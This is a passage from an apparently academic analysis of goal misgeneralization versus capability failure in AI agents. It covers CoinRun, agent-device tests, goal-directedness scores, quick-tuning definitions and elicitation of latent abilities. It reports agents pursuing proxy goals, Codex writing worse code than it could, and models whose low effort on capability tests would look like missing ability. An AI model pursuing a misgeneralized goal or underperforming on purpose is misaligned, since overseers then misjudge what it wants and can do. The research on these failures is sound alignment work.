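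This is a difficulty for anyone who thinks each learned feature belongs either to the system's skills or to its goals. Someone who instead applies the distinction to the system's behavior in a particular setting has less difficulty, and can accept both verdicts because the agent would behave differently in the two tests.

### Judging which targets are within reach

Agents that choose their own targets pose a different challenge. The agents in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* have a generator, which proposes situations to aim for, and can also have an evaluator, which estimates how many steps it would take to reach them. Some proposed targets can't exist in the agent's world, and others exist but can't be reached from the agent's current situation. For example, an agent that has to collect a sword and a shield might already have the sword. It can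 no longer reach a situation where it has only the shield, though it may have been in one in an earlier episode.

The evaluator learns to estimate the distance to a target as one step more than its estimate from the next situation. The distance is zero if the agent has reached the target, and infinite if the episode ends before the agent reaches it. When training includes targets that the agent can't reach, the estimates for those targets keep growing, and the agent can learn to reject them. If the evaluator trains only on targets the agent did reach, it may never learn that some targets can't be reached.

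Judging a target is therefore a capability, as the thesis points out. When this judgement fails in a new setting, the agent may head for a target it should have rejected. An observer would see it pursuing the wrong target, although the original mistake was about its own abilities.

This shows that a failure of skill can produce what looks like a wrong goal. But the targets are only intermediate goals. An agent that tries to get back to having only the shield may still be trying to complete the task its designers set, but with a bad plan. The CoinRun agent is different if the usual reading is right, because reaching the end of the level isn't a mistaken plan for getting the coin. The argument from planning agents is therefore stronger for intermediate goals than for final ones. It also depends on a design in which the agent's estimate of what is reachable helps determine what it pursues.

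### From one cause to one kind

Even if every example so far involves separated features, the conclusion still depends on the premise that failures with the same cause are of the same kind. This is the weakest step in the argument. A hard frost can burst a water pipe and kill a lemon tree, but these are different kinds of damage and call for different remedies.

Shah and colleagues already accept something close to a common cause for lost skills and wrong goals. In their general account of misgeneralization, two settings of a network's parameters can do equally well in training but behave differently in a new situation. Which one training produces depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance. They still single out goal misgeneralization because it can do more harm.

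The argument is a bigger challenge to Langosco and colleagues, who call goal misgeneralization a natural category because it "has distinct causes and poses distinct problems". The Pong results cast doubt on the claim about causes, since a spurious correlation can also destroy a skill. The claim about problems doesn't depend on the claim about causes.

A proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives another reason not to infer one kind of failure from one cause. Suppose two goals have exactly the same best policies in every training setting, but in some new setting every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly by the first. An agent that is highly capable at pursuing the second goal in all settings, and whose model of the world is correct apart from the goal, is then also optimal for the first goal in training. If training can return any capable agent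 that is optimal for the first goal there, it can return this one, which will competently do the wrong thing in the new setting without any failure of skill or false belief about the world.

So ambiguous training can leave an agent with a wrong goal but no other fault. Presumably it can also leave an agent that has the right goal but misjudges where the ball is. The proof doesn't show how often training produces either kind of agent. It also assumes that one can specify an agent's goal separately from its model of the world, and a defender of the collapse argument will reply that a network trained on CoinRun may have no such division. That is fair, but the dispute is then about how to describe networks, and pointing to a common cause won't settle it.

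To show that the two failures are one kind, one would have to establish at least three more things. First, capability failures in general come from separated features, including failures on tasks that are simply harder. Second, nothing about a system, internal or external, determines whether a misextended feature belongs to its skills or its goals. CoinRun and the wolf classifier make this plausible for some systems, but better tests may settle cases that existing tests leave undecided. Third, the two failures have the same consequences and respond to the same corrections. This is doubtful if contrary evidence can correct a wrong prediction but leave a wrong goal unchanged.

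The common cause also doesn't explain why the CoinRun agent kept its skill after the shift while the Pong agent lost it. Nobody who knew only that some features were no longer correlated could have predicted which agent would keep playing well.

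## Classifying a failure by whether behaviour stays goal-directed

Two failures can have the same cause and still look very different from outside. One agent takes a short path to the wrong place, while another wanders or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this difference. An observer compares two explanations of the agent's path, one in which the agent pursues some goal and one in which it follows a fixed rule with no goal. The observer doesn't need to know which features stopped occurring together, or why.

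### Goals and rules as rival explanations

The comparison comes from "Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" by Orseau and colleagues. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that people can explain the same system mechanically or by its beliefs and goals, then calculate which kind of explanation makes the observed behaviour more probable.

Let τ be a path, meaning everything the system observed and did in one run. If the system were pursuing a reward R, it would take this path with some probability p_agt(τ | R). If it were following a fixed rule d, the probability would be p_dev(τ | d). The observer doesn't know the right reward or rule in advance, so Langosco and colleagues add up all the candidates, each weighted by its prior probability η:

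p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first sum is the agent mixture and the second is the device mixture. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new setting and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its paths there.

The definition also gives a probability for each possible behavioural goal, once the observer has seen the path:

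η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

To calculate any of this, the observer has to assume something about how well a goal-seeking system acts. One common choice makes a path more probable the more reward it collects, in proportion to exp(R(τ)). For their own calculation, Langosco and colleagues follow Orseau and colleagues and assume an agent that takes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They average over every ε from 0 to 1, so the observer needn't know how clumsy the agent is. If there are four possible moves, exactly one of them is best at each step, and the agent makes k best moves out of T, the average is

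p_agt(τ | R) = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k) × 3^(T − k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. Suppose an agent makes 20 moves, all of them best for reaching square A but only 10 of them best for reaching square B. The path has a probability of 1/21 if the goal is A, and about 11 billion times less if it is B. If the two goals started out equally likely, the observer can be almost certain that A is the better description.

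Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it. They report −ln p for each mixture, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 2.3 means a factor of 10 in probability. A system that ran in circles scored 18.0 as a device and 37.5 as an agent. One that went straight to a balloon scored 18.2 as a device and 11.3 as an agent. The agent explanation was also better for a system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. A rule for turning at walls better explained the path of a system that followed the walls, although that system might seem to want to avoid them.

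### Four kinds of path on a grid

To check the definition, Langosco and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 20 squares, some of them blocked by walls. They didn't train any agents for this. They wrote procedures that generated four kinds of path, each starting from a random square:

- In the ordinary case, the path is the shortest one to a fixed goal.
- For goal misgeneralization, the intended goal moves to a random square, but the path still goes to the old one.
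- For a capability failure, the path consists of random moves for 50 steps. If it happens to cross the route that the policy memorized in training, it follows that route to the goal.
- In the robust case, the goal moves and the path goes to its new position.

The agent mixture gave equal weight to every accessible square as a possible goal, and also included the goal "wherever the intended goal is". The device mixture gave equal weight to all rules that depend on the last move and the kind of square ahead. Agents and devices started out equally likely.

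| Kind of path | −ln p as an agent | −ln p as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula classifies all four paths as expected, so it can separate clear cases. Real failures may fall between the two categories, though, and the researchers made each path to fit one of them. They modelled the wrong-goal paths on their maze agents and the capability failures on a policy that had memorized a single route.

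The result for the capability failure is also weaker than it looks. Guessing uniformly among four options for each of the 50 random moves gives −ln p = 50 × ln 4 = 69.3, so the device mixture did no better than guessing. Nobody has found a rule behind the behaviour. Neither the device explanation nor the agent explanation accounts for it, and the agent explanation is slightly worse.

### How much the verdicts depend on the starting odds

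Langosco and colleagues don't calculate results for unequal prior probabilities of agents and devices, but these can be worked out from their table. A probability of 0.0674 means odds of 13.8 to 1 in favour of a device, so an observer who initially thought agents more than 14 times as likely as devices would classify the random walker as an agent. (The rounded values of 72 and 69 would give about 20 to 1, a discrepancy that rounding can explain.) For the wrong-goal path, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, which gives odds of about 8 million to 1 in favour of an agent. An observer would have to start out almost certain that the system was a device to classify it as one.

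The verdict of goal misgeneralization holds up very well when the starting odds change, but the verdict of capability failure doesn't. Someone who studies only trained game-playing agents might reasonably start at odds of 14 to 1. A longer path doesn't necessarily make the verdict of capability failure more secure. When Orseau and colleagues had a system move at random for 100 steps, the probability that it was a device was still only 0.92.

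Allowing the goal to change can have a much larger effect. In another example from Orseau and colleagues, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When an agent had to keep the same goal throughout, the path scored 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device (lower is better), which favours a device by about a trillion to one. When they allowed a small chance of changing goals at each step, the agent score improved to 30.3, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. Langosco and colleagues left out this option, so a system that switched goals halfway would score badly as an agent in their version.

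### Adding goals to the list

Every goal in the grid check is a place to reach. Suppose an observer also permits the goal "follow this route", with a reward for making exactly the 50 moves that the random walker made. Every move is a best move under this goal, so the path has a probability of 1/51. If the observer adds this one route to a list of about 400 squares and weights them all equally, the agent score is ln 51 + ln 401, or about 9.9. The device score is still 69, so the random walker now counts as an agent, by odds of more than 10²⁵ to one.

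But this observer picked the route after seeing the walk. To be fair, they would have to include every other 50-move route as well. Weighting all 4⁵⁰ routes equally adds 69.3 to the score, which brings the total to about 73, and the test again classifies the walker as a device. This penalty for specifying the goal prevents the test from classifying everything as goal-directed. A preference for short descriptions has a similar effect, because "the right-hand end" is much shorter than a list of 50 arbitrary moves. As with Armstrong's natural refactorings, though, the length of a description depends on the features available to describe the goal.

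Orseau and colleagues warn that if an observer can redescribe any device as an agent with only a small penalty, everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalizing long goals more heavily. This is a sensible correction, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

The goal "stay here" is harder to rule out because it is so simple. Suppose an agent gets stuck and pushes against the same wall for 50 moves. If the reward for being on a square arrives at every step, "stay here" is already on the list of goals, and the probability of the path is 1/51 × 1/400, or about 1 in 20,000. The device formula that Orseau and colleagues use gives nearly the same probability, about 1 in 23,000. Langosco and colleagues describe a device mixture in which a single error rate applies to the whole rule. This gives about 1 in 200, which favours a device by 100 to 1. Both versions of the device mixture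 are reasonable. Getting stuck is one of the two outcomes that counted as a capability failure in CoinRun.

The test also makes an assumption about how agents plan. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour uniquely determines both a system's goal and its method of planning. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some simple explanations are badly wrong about the goal. The agent mixture avoids this only by assuming in advance that the planner makes the best move apart from random slips. If a system had the intended goal but made the same planning mistake every time, its path might fit some other goal perfectly, and the test would then misclassify a lost skill as a wrong goal.

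Even so, the test is a problem for the argument that the two failures are one kind. On the grid, the path alone favours one explanation by millions to one if the observer fixes the possible goals, rules and method of planning before seeing the path. Those odds would be the same even if the two failures had a common cause.

The test is less useful for the cases that make the argument attractive. For the Pong agent that matches a frozen opponent, the rule ("move to the height of the other paddle") is about as long as the goal ("be level with the other paddle"), so describing the agent as goal-directed adds little, as with a thermostat. The test also classifies behaviour in one setting rather than the learned feature behind it.

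### Running through the wall

Nobody calculated the two mixtures for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful prior probabilities for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments. They judged by eye that the CoinRun agent was pursuing a proxy, then ran an experiment to find out which one.

Two candidate descriptions of the agent's behaviour were "move right" and "get to the end wall". Either one would give the same path in an ordinary level, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. This is strong evidence that "move right" describes what the agent does.

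The critic, which estimates future reward, by contrast gave its highest estimate in a typical run when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, not after the agent had passed through. The earlier comparison, in which a visible coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates, used 950 images. The researchers also mapped which pixels affected the estimate most. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although the maps don't rule out that the coin had some influence.

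Langosco and colleagues conclude that the agent's actor and critic learned different proxies, even though both use features from the same image-processing network. The actor, which chooses the moves, learned to move right, while the critic learned to value reaching the wall. The researchers suggest that such a mismatch could lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right values.

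However, the critic doesn't choose any moves. It predicts reward, and a high estimate at a wall with no coin is a false prediction, so one could call its error a failure of skill. On that reading, the actor has a wrong goal and the critic has lost a skill in the same run. The agent-device test can't detect this, because an observer who sees only the path learns nothing about the critic. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on where one draws the boundary between it and its surroundings. In CoinRun, a boundary around the actor alone gives one goal, but extending it to the whole network gives two conflicting candidates.

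The permeable wall also makes it easier to describe the actor as a device. The rule "press right, and jump when something is in the way" specifies no destination, and an agent following it would run straight through a permeable wall. The rule would have to be more complicated to deal with moving enemies and gaps, and the more complicated it gets, the better the goal explanation looks by comparison. But if a short enough rule explained the runs better, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization would not meet the formal definition of the term.

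### Measures that came later

A simpler check is to score the agent on the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues never trained the agent on the proxy, but they measured how much reward it would have earned if the proxy had been the goal. A low score on the true goal and a high score on the proxy is good evidence that the agent kept its skill. They found it difficult to define a proxy for the game with keys and chests, so they counted the keys the agent was carrying. The test levels had at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on collecting them. Scoring the agent on the proxy requires far less calculation than the two mixtures, but it works only if someone has already guessed the proxy.

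MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a given goal, they consider every level of success that an agent could have. At each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the agent. They then find which of these policies best predicts the actual behaviour, and subtract the result of guessing at random:

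score = average ln(probability of each action under the best predictor) − average ln(probability under random guessing).

The researchers add up the results when there are several decisions. Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor assigns that choice a probability of 80%. The average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always goes the other way also scores 0.69, because the score measures how far the result is from chance. The researchers note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

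This measure has no device mixture, so the only alternative to a goal is random behaviour. If an observer allows any goal defined over squares, "stay here" predicts every move of the agent stuck against a wall, so the agent gets the maximum score for goal-directedness.

One of the experiments shows another way to misidentify a goal. An agent had to cross a grid beside a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the area that counted as the goal. The agent's policy was optimal for the true reward, but the score for that reward fell because reaching a larger area is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest part of the area, so a goal covering only that part fitted its behaviour better. An observer who relied on this narrower goal could wrongly expect the agent to ignore the rest of the area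 if the nearest part became unavailable.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if the observer may define goals over the policy's own actions. This is the same problem as with "follow this route". The score also applies only to the situations in which it was measured. They suggest that a true goal would keep predicting behaviour after a distribution shift, while a spurious one would stop, but they leave this for future work. For goal misgeneralization, behaviour after the shift matters most, because "get the coin" and "get to the end" predict the same moves in ordinary CoinRun levels and so would get the same score.

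Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, a mouse is in a grid where every route leads into a black hole. Moving at random is then as good a way of reaching the black hole as any other, and whether the mouse has that goal depends on how the observer sets up the model. They also ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the model someone uses for it.

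The objection is right about how finely one can specify a goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that their CoinRun agent could have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall, until the permeable wall made that unlikely. But we can be unsure which goal a system has and still know that some goal explains its behaviour. For example, we can distinguish a mouse that takes the shortest path to every piece of cheese from one that wanders at random, even if we don't know which kind of cheese the mouse prefers. The objection is therefore stronger against the posterior over goals than against the comparison between agents and devices.

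Looking inside a network doesn't automatically show whether it is goal-directed. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, built classifiers to detect goal-directedness, but found it hard to determine the right answer outside toy examples. They couldn't use success on a task as the standard, because that would assume what they wanted to test. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at identifying the task from a network's raw weights. This test is demanding because very different weights can produce the same behaviour, and the result doesn't rule out finding signs of a goal in a network's activity while it works.

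A newer formal definition does not use devices. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an agent misgeneralizes if it acts optimally for the training goal in every training setting, but in the new settings acts optimally for some other goal and very badly for the training goal. This is stricter than asking for a better explanation, because an agent that made a few mistakes while pursuing the wrong goal would no longer qualify. But the definition is too loose in another way, because as written it puts no limit on the other goal. If all outcomes satisfy that goal equally, every policy is optimal for it, including a random one. The definition also assumes that the agent and the world share the same variables, so it leaves out the mismatches between concepts that concern Armstrong.

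Researchers still have no agreed definition of a goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things the field needs. Researchers can already measure an AI system's time horizon, which is the difficulty of the hardest tasks on which it succeeds about half the time. This measures how capable the system is, but not what it is trying to do.

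Work on language models has made the overlap between goals and capabilities more obvious. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids written as text. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance, but it made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. The researchers warn that an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability to succeed, in which case its failures would be weak evidence about its goal.

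In another test, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. This resembles the behaviour of the agent that collected too many keys in the experiments by Langosco and colleagues. However, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of those runs, so its reward was not low and the formal definition doesn't apply. A mild attraction to a proxy can go unnoticed under that definition until the model is in a setting where the attraction makes its reward low.

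Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort directly. They define goal-directedness as the share of its own potential that a system achieves:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score possible with the system's abilities − random score).

A weak system that does its best gets 1, and a strong system that acts at random gets 0. To estimate the best possible score, the researchers tested each ability separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, using a measuring tool whose readings varied slightly. The researchers first had it estimate one block's height as a separate task, then simulated how tall a tower it would build if it measured just as carefully during the main task.

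Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. One measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. These models had the ability and weren't obviously pursuing anything else, so their failures don't fit well into either category. An agent-device test would probably classify them as agents with a high rate of slips.

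Everitt and colleagues measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt. They point out that a model might also have learned to keep its answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score could therefore come from a lack of effort or from effort towards something else. A score below 0 is more informative, because it means the system did worse than chance. The agent that skilfully followed the wrong guide in the sphere game would get a negative score, while the CoinRun agent, which still hits some coins by accident, might not. The method works only if the separate tests show what the system can do. If a model doesn't make a full effort on those tests either, its lack of effort will look like a lack of ability.

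## Classifying a failure by whether the ability can be brought out

One way to find out what a system could have done is to test each ability separately. Shah and colleagues propose a more direct way: adjust the system a little and see whether it then succeeds. They define a model as capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with teaching it the task from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a small amount of extra training. They define a goal as any task the model already performs well in that setting without tuning.

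Shah and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when a model has the capabilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour in the new setting achieves some other goal. Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't require the model to have those capabilities. Shah and colleagues add the requirement because they would call it a capability failure if the model couldn't have pursued the intended goal.

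This definition puts goals and capabilities on a single scale of how much tuning is needed, since a goal is a capability that needs no tuning. If the model does the intended task without tuning, there is no failure. If it needs a little tuning to do the task, and is doing something else well, it has the wrong goal. If it needs a lot, it lacks the ability. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional and hope later work will improve it.

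### An assistant that books flights

Their simplest example is a flight-booking assistant that learns from the choices of a user called Alice. It scores each flight by multiplying each of three features (cost, number of stops and whether any part of the trip is at night) by its own weight and adding up the results, then books the flight with the highest score. It learns by searching for weights that reproduce Alice's past choices.

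Alice's weights are [−1, −5, −3], so she dislikes high prices and night flights, and dislikes stops most. The assistant happens to find [1, −5, 2], so it treats high prices and night flights as good. The table gives the scores for two training lists and for a new list constructed to distinguish the two sets of weights.

| List | Cost | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
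| Training 1 (Alice's choice) | 7 | 0 | yes | −10 | 9 |
| Training 1 | 4 | 1 | yes | −12 | 1 |
| Training 1 | 8 | 1 | no | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 (Alice's choice) | 8 | 0 | yes | −11 | 10 |
| Training 2 | 5 | 1 | yes | −13 | 2 |
| Training 2 | 7 | 1 | no | −12 | 2 |
| New | 4 | 0 | no | −4 | 4 |
| New | 9 | 0 | yes | −12 | 11 |

In both training lists, Alice took the only non-stop flight, although it left at night and wasn't the cheapest. If c, s and n are the weights on cost, stops and night flights, her choices require only that

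s ≤ 3c and s ≤ n − |c|.

A strong enough dislike of stops meets both conditions, whatever the other two weights are. In the new list, both flights are non-stop, so the choice depends on the other two weights. Alice would take the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight.

Shah and colleagues admit that what quick tuning means here is "a thorny question". They assume that someone can change the three weights directly. Setting them to [−1, −5, −3] makes the assistant book what Alice wants, so it had that capability and its failure was a goal failure. It is also capable of always booking the most expensive flight, with weights of [1, 0, 0]. But no weights would make it choose the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them.

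This is the clearest candidate so far for a distinction that survives the argument from a common cause. A failure is a goal failure if the system gives the wrong weight to a feature it has, and a capability failure if the task needs a feature the system lacks.

The distinction can also separate systems that behave identically. Suppose Alice refuses to fly with a certain airline. One assistant records each flight's airline but gives it a weight of 0, and another doesn't record the airline. Their other weights are the same, so they will book the same flights from every list and get the same result on the agent-device test. But changing one number, the airline's weight, corrects only the first assistant.

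However, a programmer could add an airline feature to the second assistant in a few minutes. If that counts as quick tuning, the second assistant was capable too. To classify it as incapable, we need a rule for which changes bring out an ability and which add one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of Shah and colleagues' idea, allows any technique that uses abilities "latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities", but this wording assumes the distinction the test is supposed to draw.

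Features can also be entangled. Suppose an assistant has only two features, cost and inconvenience, where inconvenience is the number of stops, plus 1 for a night flight. A weight of −5 on inconvenience reproduces Alice's choices when every flight is in the daytime, and a weight of −3 does when every flight is non-stop. Now suppose the choice is between a daytime flight with one stop at a cost of 4 and a non-stop night flight at a cost of 5. Alice prefers the night flight, which she values at −8, compared with −9 for the daytime flight. Both flights have an inconvenience of 1, so the assistant can only compare their costs, and it picks the cheaper one unless someone makes it prefer high prices. It is capable in the first two settings but not in a third that mixes them. Shah and colleagues' definition allows for this because it always refers to a setting, but it means that whether an assistant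 has a feature isn't a yes-or-no question.

### Shields, sums and a false guide

The flight assistant has three weights with known meanings, whereas a neural network has millions or billions of unlabeled ones. Shah and colleagues nevertheless classify several failures of neural networks as goal misgeneralization. In each case, a critic could name a skill the network lacked.

One of their agents moves around a grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple is worth 1 point, and a monster's attack takes away 1 point unless the agent has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. In training, each episode lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In the test, episodes lasted 200 steps, and the agent often destroyed every monster. Shields were then useless, but the agent kept collecting many of them and got fewer apples than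 an agent trained on long episodes.

This agent's input marks monsters separately from everything else, and the agent dodges them, so its network must be using information about where they are. The agent can also collect apples. Its failure therefore looks like a wrong weight on features it already has. But the intended behaviour requires a combination that prefers shields only while monsters remain. The network may never have formed that combination, so a critic could say that the agent never learned to judge when a shield is useful.

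Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem. But Shah and colleagues trained those agents from scratch for at least 3 billion steps each, so the result doesn't show how quickly the original agent could have changed its behavior.

The language model Gopher failed at simple sums. Its prompt said to give the value of an expression once all the variables were known. The prompt also contained ten sample conversations in which a computer evaluates an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, by asking for each value and then giving the answer. Given 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering.

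Given −1 + g, Gopher asked for g and then answered, so it could pick out an unknown and stop when it had the value. This suggests it could also tell when nothing was unknown. Adding a sample conversation with no unknowns to the prompt would probably have stopped the needless questions. By the quick-tuning test, Gopher would then have been capable all along. A critic could reply that the extra example taught it to handle a new kind of case. One more example adds 10% to the examples in the prompt but a negligible amount to everything Gopher had learned before, so the verdict depends on whether "from scratch" refers to learning from the prompt or to all of Gopher's earlier learning.

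The agent that followed a wrong guide in the sphere game is harder for Shah and colleagues to classify. It could see its penalties, but to reach the intended goal it would have had to treat them as evidence against the guide, stop following it, and search for the right order itself. Guides in training were always right, so the agent had no need to check them. Shah and colleagues list its capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent, which aren't enough to find the order when the only guide is wrong. By their definition, then, this could be a capability failure.

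*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* adds a condition that would help here. It calls a model misaligned only if the model can distinguish between situations in which the user wants different things. The agent in the sphere game would therefore have to be able to tell a good guide from a bad one, and nobody has shown that it can.

Shah and colleagues report no quick-tuning test on any of these three systems. The closest is an experiment in the earlier paper on Codex, a language model trained to write code. The researchers gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either correct or subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

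The correct examples show that Codex could write better code. It's less clear that Codex could tell when the user wanted better code, because the researchers assumed, without testing, that fine-tuning could easily teach it to detect the instruction. They also considered whether the faulty examples were so unusual that they reduced Codex's ability to write good code. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, since its training data included plenty of poor code.

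### How much tuning counts as quick

Suppose someone did retrain the shield-collecting agent, and it learned to ignore useless shields after 50 million steps, 5% of the 1 billion that a new network needed. Two observers could agree on every fact about the agent and still classify its failure differently. One who allows retraining to take up to 10% of the steps a new network needs would say that the agent had a wrong goal, while one who allows only 1% would say that it lacked an ability.

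Published definitions differ in this way. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (altering the network's internal activity as it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. So a model that needs a few training examples lacks the ability by this standard, but has it by Shah and colleagues' standard.

Recent measurements show how small the tuning can be. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) look for the shortest program that makes a given language model reach a given score. The program's length includes any prompt, training data or new weights it uses, but not the model itself or standard software. Before adaptation, their models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about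 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%.

The researchers also tried their methods on networks with random weights. For the smaller Olmo3-7B, the best score they reached from a random start was 1.1%, against 67.6% after the model's initial training on text. This is good evidence that the initial training, rather than the short programs, had supplied most of what the task required.

Still, they found no principled way to choose a single program length and score that would count as superficial adaptation, so they report the whole trade-off. For Olmo3-32B, the best score with a program of about 151 kilobytes was 78.4%. Someone who required 70% could call the model capable with a program of 5,000 bits, while someone who required 75% might have to allow a much longer one. The length needed also depends on the stage of training. To reach its best score, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million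 bits after its initial training, but after further training by its developers, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. That later training included GSM8K's training problems, which could explain part of the drop in length.

Whether an ability can be brought out also depends on how the model is tuned and what counts as success. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adapted a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, by training only 13 new ones. Reinforcement learning raised its score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while training the same number of parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%. With a pass mark of 90%, the model would count as capable when tuned by reinforcement learning but not when tuned by imitation.

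The 13 tuned parameters take up only 26 bytes, but the reinforcement learning went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, for a total of 90,000 attempts. The starting score is also uncertain, because Morris and colleagues quote another evaluation in which the untuned model already scored 88.2%. The gains are clearer on harder material. Across six mathematics tests, tuning 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the average improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

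*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports similar results for randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half of the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The improvement followed a smooth S-shaped curve, so there is no obvious cutoff in the data for what counts as quick tuning.

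Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain why a small change in method can make an ability seem to appear from nowhere. Much reinforcement learning for language models penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a strength of β. For two possible responses a and b with rewards R(a) and R(b), the best policy under this penalty satisfies

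new odds of a over b = old odds × exp[(R(a) − R(b)) / β].

Suppose the better response starts out 1,000 times less likely than the worse one and earns 1 more unit of reward. After training with β at 0.2, it is still less likely, by about 7 to 1. With β at 0.1, it becomes more likely, by about 22 to 1. In both cases the model could already produce the response before training. But if the response occurred once in 1,000 answers, a tester who looked at ten answers would have had only about a 1% chance of seeing it, compared with 63% for a tester who looked at 1,000.

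Li and Liu therefore define what a model can do relative to the original model, how its answers are chosen and scored, and the available computation. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also defines ability by probability. A task is within a model's ability if the chance of success is above a chosen threshold, beyond the model's ability if the chance is practically zero, and in an intermediate zone if the chance falls between the two.

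Slow learning doesn't prove that an ability is missing, either. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earned a point for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. The agent became good at chopping, wiped out the trees in most copies of the game, and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back once they were all gone, the agent never recovered, because it had nothing to practise on. The same network might have learned much faster in a fresh forest, so the delay reflects the surroundings as much as the network.

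### Eliciting and teaching

The choice of budget would matter less if there were a natural gap between abilities that tuning brings out and abilities that it has to create. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call these eliciting and teaching, and propose a way to tell them apart. They measure how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples:

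excess description length = total loss on the examples when the model first meets them − number of examples × the final model's average loss on new ones.

Loss measures surprise in bits. Suppose a model's losses on four successive training examples are 3, 1, 1 and 1, and its final loss on new examples is 1. Its total loss is 6 bits, and four examples at the final loss would total 4, so it has absorbed 2 bits from training. A second model starts and finishes at the same loss, but its losses on the four examples are 3, 3, 3 and 2, so it has absorbed 11 − 4 = 7 bits. Scores before and after training would not distinguish the two models, but the first looks more like a model that already had the ability and needed little information to bring it out.

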